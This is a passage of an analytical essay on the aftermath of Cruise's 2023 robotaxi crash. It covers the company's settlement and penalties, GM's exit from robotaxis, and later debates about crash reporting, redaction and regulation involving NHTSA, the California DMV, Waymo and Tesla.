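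It is harder to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion as written, which was about regulators in general. The firm had also examined the written reports, and blamed their omissions largely on bad procedure. Its conclusion was provisional, and prosecutors later interviewed witnesses of their own. But the firm already had full access to Cruise's records, so newly discovered documents seem unlikely to explain the difference.

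The wording of the charge may explain more, because an intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than an intent to deceive the investigators. If an employee knew that NHTSA had the video but left the dragging out of the report so that the agency would concentrate on the Nissan, that employee would have meant to influence the investigation without necessarily expecting to hide anything. This reading would also be consistent with Quinn Emanuel's point that Cruise had sent NHTSA the video. It is only a possible reading, because prosecutors did not specify in their published summary of the agreement who had the intent or what they hoped to achieve.

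No court tested the evidence behind Cruise's admission, and a company facing trial has good reasons to accept a charge it might have beaten. The prosecutors charged the company rather than any individual, though they said the employees identified as responsible had left. Even so, Cruise formally admitted something very damaging to itself, and that should count for more than the opinion of a firm it had hired. There is still no proof of a plan to hide the dragging from every regulator, but after the admission, the claim that Cruise's written report was merely careless is no longer credible.

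Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating. They cited its thorough internal investigation and its decision to publish the findings, along with the following steps:

- pointing out facts likely to interest the government;
- presenting information that prosecutors could not otherwise have obtained;
- sharing some documents protected by legal privilege;
- making witnesses available;
- improving its operations.

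Publishing the Quinn Emanuel report therefore helped Cruise obtain lenient terms for conduct that the report had described more favorably than the charge did. Prosecutors can value a company's openness without accepting its lawyers' conclusions. However, Cruise told the government about its internal investigation only after learning that the government had opened its own, so it had not turned itself in. The prosecutors did not say how much larger the fine would have been without the cooperation. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* called the outcome a "relatively light punishment".

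### The fines beside the losses

The penalties were tiny compared with GM's spending on Cruise. The company figures below come from General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025), and the figure for the payment to the pedestrian comes from SFist.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| CPUC penalty | $112,500 |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1,500,000 |
| Criminal fine | $500,000 |
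| **Total public penalties** | **$2,112,500** |
| Settlement with the injured pedestrian | $8 million |
| GM's charge for ending robotaxi funding | $0.5 billion |
| Cruise's operating loss, 2024 | $3.04 billion |
| Cruise's operating loss, 2023 | $3.48 billion |

At its 2024 rate, Cruise lost the equivalent of all three penalties combined about every six hours. Shepardson and Eckert's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* puts GM's investment since 2016 at more than $10 billion. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* gives a similar figure for Cruise's operating losses over the same period, against revenue of less than $500 million. The two figures largely cover the same money, so adding them would count much of it twice. KQED also puts GM's investment at only $2.4 billion, presumably because that figure leaves out much of the spending that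 kept Cruise running.

Fines this small could hardly have deterred a company with Cruise's budget. The DMV's suspension carried no fine but harmed the company's business far more.

### Why GM gave up on robotaxis

GM announced on 10 December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) cited "the considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM, which by then owned about 90 percent of Cruise, planned to buy out the other shareholders and combine Cruise's engineers with its own. The combined team would work on personal cars, building on Super Cruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. GM expected to save more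 than $1 billion a year.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). GM's exit also disrupted plans by Honda, another Cruise investor, to start a driverless service in Japan in early 2026. Honda said it would reassess those plans.

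"GM are a bunch of dummies," Vogt wrote on X, in a post quoted by Benzinga. He had also attacked the company in July, when it cancelled the Origin, Cruise's planned shuttle without a steering wheel. Hogan (2024), in *GM 'Repeatedly Fumbles The Ball' On New Technology, Ex-Cruise CEO Says*, reported his complaint that GM kept squandering its lead in technology. Vogt was in charge when Cruise lost its permits, so he had an obvious interest in blaming its owner.

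GM's statement did not mention the crash, but GM had little reason to remind investors of it. The case for blaming GM's exit on Cruise's handling of the crash rests mainly on lost time. After the job cuts of December 2023, GM announced in January 2024 that it would cut spending on Cruise by about $1 billion that year, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (2024). By the time of the criminal settlement, Cruise had only recently resumed supervised driving in Phoenix and Dallas. Courthouse News reported that its rival Waymo was then providing more than 150,000 driverless trips a week and had just opened its Los Angeles service to everyone. Some of the competition that GM cited therefore reflected a gap that had widened while Cruise was off the road. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, also said that the company had been assessing its self-driving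 strategy "over the past year" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2024), which puts the start of the review soon after the suspension.

Cruise's finances could explain GM's exit even without the crash. In 2023 Cruise took in $102 million, about a tenth of the annual revenue GM had wanted by 2025, and spent $3.58 billion, even though its driverless cars were running until late October. Ford closed Argo AI, the self-driving company it owned with Volkswagen, about two years before GM's announcement because it did not expect the company to make a profit for years.

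Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, since the DMV suspended them partly because it found the cars unsafe. The crash and the way Cruise handled it probably set the company back a year that it could not spare, and its losses explain why GM would not pay for it to catch up. No one can know whether GM would have stayed in the business without the scandal, but it would still have had to spend billions of dollars more to compete with a strong rival.

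### What became of the obligations

The NHTSA order still applied after GM's takeover because its terms bind Cruise's parents and successors. Cruise also waived any defence based on a change in its corporate structure. The order was due to expire after two years, in late September 2026, but NHTSA could extend some or all of its terms for up to another year by giving at least 30 days' written notice. It is unclear whether the agency did so.

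The end of the robotaxi programme removed much of what Cruise had agreed to report. Without a fleet, it would have few miles or traffic violations to report to NHTSA, and no stranded robotaxis to report to the CPUC. The conditions rested on the expectation that Cruise would return to the road and that regulators would need to watch it closely.

The prosecution agreement runs until November 2027, and until then prosecutors can revive the charge if they find that the company has broken the agreement. Their announcement did not address a change of ownership, and it is unclear whether GM has kept up the annual reports that Cruise promised.

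## How the case has been used in debates on incident reporting and public trust since 2025

When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, other companies were already running theirs on public roads, and Cruise's promises to regulators did not bind them. In summer 2026 Aleksandar Bauranov, a management consultant who used to research aviation safety, argued in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the industry had learned too little from the crash. He wants regulators to treat robotaxi crashes the way they treat plane crashes, as information that every operator has to act on.

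Bauranov's main evidence is what robotaxis do after they hit something. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier during a turn and began to pull over, as the Cruise car had. It kept going with the barrier caught on it and scraped five parked vehicles before it stopped. Bauranov also cites cases in NHTSA's crash database in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Other failures have also recurred. Waymo cars, for example, illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in a single school year.

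The barrier crash closely resembles Cruise's pullover manoeuvre, although nobody was under the Waymo car. The database cases are weaker evidence, because Bauranov does not count them or compare them with the miles driven. Moving after a minor contact can also be the right choice, such as when a car needs to clear a junction. The Cruise car's mistake was moving without establishing whether anyone was underneath.

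Bauranov makes a stronger case about why one company's fix does not reach the others. NHTSA can compel a recall of vehicles that share a defective design, which works well for a faulty ignition switch. Cruise's recall in November 2023 covered only its own cars and did not require Waymo to check whether its different software could make a similar mistake.

### Proposals borrowed from aviation

After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, aviation authorities required airline pilots worldwide to train for high-altitude stalls, and Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330s and A340s. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have similar reach. The table lists his proposals, and the last column gives an assessment of how each would have affected Cruise's failure to report the dragging.

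| Proposal | How it would work | Would it have exposed Cruise's omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Common incident taxonomy | NHTSA defines categories of incident and hazardous behaviour that all companies use | Possibly, if the form had asked whether the car moved after impact |
| Directives for all operators | NHTSA describes an unsafe behaviour and sets a deadline for every company to show that it has dealt with it | No, because NHTSA must first know about the behaviour |
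| Wider reporting | Companies also report near-misses, sensor problems, emergency braking and remote takeovers | No, because the crash was already reportable |
| Independent analysis | Outside investigators publish findings on the most significant incidents | Probably, if they obtained the video and vehicle data themselves |

Of these ideas, the taxonomy might have mattered most on 3 October 2023. Cruise's staff left the dragging out of a free-text narrative, and some later argued that the order did not require them to include it. They could not have argued that if the form had included a yes-or-no question about dragging. Companies have had trouble even with basic categories. NHTSA acknowledges that some have reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and fully automated systems as driver assistance.

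Wider reporting would address a different gap. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so close calls tend to come to light in other ways. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disrupted emergency crews.

Companies have reason to resist reporting such events because regulators may punish them for what they report. Cruise's case does not remove that worry, since the DMV might have suspended its permits even if it had been candid. A company in that position knows that disclosure will harm it, but it can only guess whether withholding the information would harm it more.

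Aviation deals with part of this problem through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976. It lets pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff report near-misses and safety concerns in confidence, without fear of retribution. NASA runs the system, and regulators, researchers and companies study the reports. Bauranov notes that robotaxi companies have no equivalent.

A confidential reporting channel might have helped at Cruise, where many employees and some contractors knew about the dragging. But anyone who believed that regulators had already seen the Full Video would have had no reason to report anything. Confidentiality also could not reasonably cover a company's duty to report a serious injury. A sensible policy would protect people who report near-misses and penalise companies that give false accounts of crashes.

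This division would be harder to apply to companies that develop AI models. Cruise's omission came out because the crash left a physical scene and other people knew about it. A local politician told *Forbes* about the dragging, and another agency told the DMV. When a model misbehaves in a developer's internal tests, there may be no injured person, fire crew or record outside the company. The Cruise case therefore supports a duty to report such failures only indirectly. If a company can leave out the central fact of a crash on a city street, it can more easily leave out something only its staff have seen. Confidential reporting by employees would matter more in such cases, since they might be the only witnesses. The comparison with Cruise is closer once a model is in public use, because users can see some of its failures.

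### Whether the new rules would have caught the omission

Federal rules have loosened since the crash. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reported that NHTSA had eliminated the one-day deadline for crash reports. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Sidley, another law firm, wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the order's basic structure was unchanged but some of its duties were significantly eased. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the changes for doing little about underreporting.

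A longer deadline helps a company that is still working out what happened. Cruise did not need a later deadline of 7 October to report the dragging, because its senior leaders had discussed it about eight hours before the company filed its 1-day report.

NHTSA has also dropped the second report that companies had to file on the tenth day, though that report did not help in 2023, because Cruise's repeated its first. Companies now have to file only monthly updates when they receive materially new information, and a company that left out a fact it already knew could say that it had received nothing new. The order separately directs companies to contact NHTSA "as soon as possible" when they find an error, but Cruise's lawyers disagreed about whether its narrative needed correcting.

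Under the order, a company that fails to report "timely, fully, or truthfully" risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. But the 2023 version already required post-crash details, and NHTSA still learned of the dragging from the video rather than the report. A duty to hand over complete recordings would have been a better safeguard than any change in deadlines. NHTSA would also need staff to watch them, and Bauranov writes that the agency lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025.

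California has moved in the opposite direction. The DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must report more about collisions and disclose how far their cars drive. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the rules are stricter about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change.

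More collision reporting alone would not have exposed the dragging, because a company can omit facts from a detailed report too. Two other changes are more relevant to how Cruise behaved. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, which would help rescuers who need to know what a car is about to do. The DMV can also now impose targeted limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. A company that expects limits like these, rather than the loss of its whole business, has less to fear from telling the DMV about a fault.

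The new rules also let police cite companies for moving violations. Koopman told ABC7 that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, though he saw some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations could be enough to motivate it.

### What Tesla kept from the public

Even a complete report may give the public little information, because the federal order lets companies claim that a crash narrative contains confidential business information if they mark the specific passages. In February, Fortune (2026) explained how Tesla, which had launched a robotaxi service in Austin the previous June, used this provision to report crashes without publishing any account of what happened.

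Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reported that Tesla had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact its crash narratives completely. Tesla released the narratives for all 17 crashes in May 2026. Electrek found that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, although some were concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two appeared to have happened while remote staff were driving the cars. The redactions had kept this detail, which is important for judging the software, from the public for months.

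Tesla still withholds from the public much of what it tells regulators. It redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of crash reports about its driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, while Electrek found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. In November 2026 Rivers, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported that the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 NHTSA questions about its new Cybercab contained no information.

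Redacting a crash narrative is less serious than omitting facts from it, as Cruise did, because NHTSA still receives the full text. But redaction prevents anyone outside NHTSA from checking the narrative. In Cruise's case, city officials who had seen video of the car dragging the pedestrian could have noticed that a published narrative left out the dragging.

Publishing a company's account of a crash does not show readers whether the account is complete. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Atlanta in October 2026. It describes each vehicle's movements, which was stationary and where a pickup truck's trailer made contact. Cruise's first account was also coherent, but it ended early, and a reader with no other source could not have known that anything was missing.

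### Waymo and the freeway restriction of November 2026

Waymo's trouble on California's freeways is the closest recent comparison with how Cruise and the DMV behaved in 2023. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. The company stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Waymo said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators". Cruise made a very similar claim in October 2023 that its own messages contradicted. No such contradiction has emerged for Waymo, but this is still only the company's own account.

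Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

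KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes a DMV statement that called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. The DMV said earlier restrictions and corrective actions had not stopped the incursions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

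The DMV was far harder on Cruise, suspending both of its driverless permits, while Waymo kept its service on city streets. The cases differ in too many other ways to show that Waymo's candour earned it milder treatment. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and the fault appeared in one type of driving that the DMV could restrict separately. A driver had also filmed the Interstate 280 incident, so Waymo could hardly have concealed it. The DMV's stated grounds do not include an accusation that Waymo misled it.

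The episode also shows that candour achieves little if the repair fails. Waymo had reported the problem, recalled the cars and changed their software, but they still drove into another construction zone. The company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with a recall over more than a dozen incursions. Vogt had similarly called the 2023 crash an "edge case" when he decided to keep Cruise's fleet running.

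Paoletto, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), reported that the DMV announced the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Even when a company informs a regulator promptly, passengers may not find out until later.

### Public trust and the rest of the industry

Bauranov writes that the Cruise incident showed how a single major accident can end a company. This overstates the crash's role, since Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year before GM gave up on it. The broader fear that one company's failure can discredit all the others fits the evidence even less well.

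Whatever Cruise did to the industry's reputation, it did not prevent its main rival, Waymo, from more than tripling its weekly driverless trips. Waymo provided more than 150,000 a week in late 2024 and more than half a million by November 2026, according to Sataua in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It served 15 US cities by August, up from the five that CBS News had listed in an earlier report. The growth also brought problems, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars repeatedly meeting situations they had no script to handle.

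Ridership is a poor measure of trust, however. It leaves out people who refuse to ride in robotaxis and pedestrians, who have no choice about sharing the streets with them. It also grows when a company opens in a new city, even if opinion there stays the same. Surveys from before and after October 2023 cannot isolate Cruise's effect, because in the same period Waymo expanded, Tesla launched its service, other robotaxis crashed, and many people took their first ride. Separating these influences would require something like comparing otherwise similar groups who had and had not heard about Cruise.

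Waymo bases its case to the public on statistics, calculating that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions. The data on deaths are even more limited. Bauranov counts two deaths in 200 million miles by February 2026 and calls this somewhat better than human drivers. That is 1.0 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 for US traffic in 2025, and one more death would have made Waymo's rate worse than the national one.

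Being slightly safer than human drivers may not be enough for the public to accept robotaxis. Bauranov cites research from the 1960s and 1980s finding that people accept risks they choose that are roughly 1,000 times greater than those imposed on them. Robotaxi passengers don't control the driving, and pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk. Bauranov concludes that the public can forgive isolated failures if it believes the system learns from them. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers as they spread, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about their limitations, including their reliance on remote staff.

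Koopman makes a related argument about individual crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing a minor injury. Waymo stressed that the child had "suddenly" entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and that a human driver would probably have hit the child harder. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replied that a careful driver would already have slowed down, because it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. He credits a mandatory report to NHTSA with revealing these details.

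The Waymo incident is stronger evidence for the value of incident reporting than anything in the Cruise case, because the report added facts that Waymo's defence had played down. Waymo emphasised the child's sudden appearance much as Cruise had emphasised the Nissan. Both accounts may have been accurate about the moment of impact while leaving out much of what the public needed to judge the car.

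Koopman warns that the first death for which Waymo is clearly at fault could threaten the company's existence, and perhaps the industry's. The industry's survival after Cruise's failure is weak evidence against this, because in 2023 passengers and investors could turn to a strong competitor. Bauranov puts Waymo's share of US robotaxi rides at more than 95 percent. If Waymo lost its permits now, most of the industry would stop operating, even if the public still trusted the other companies.
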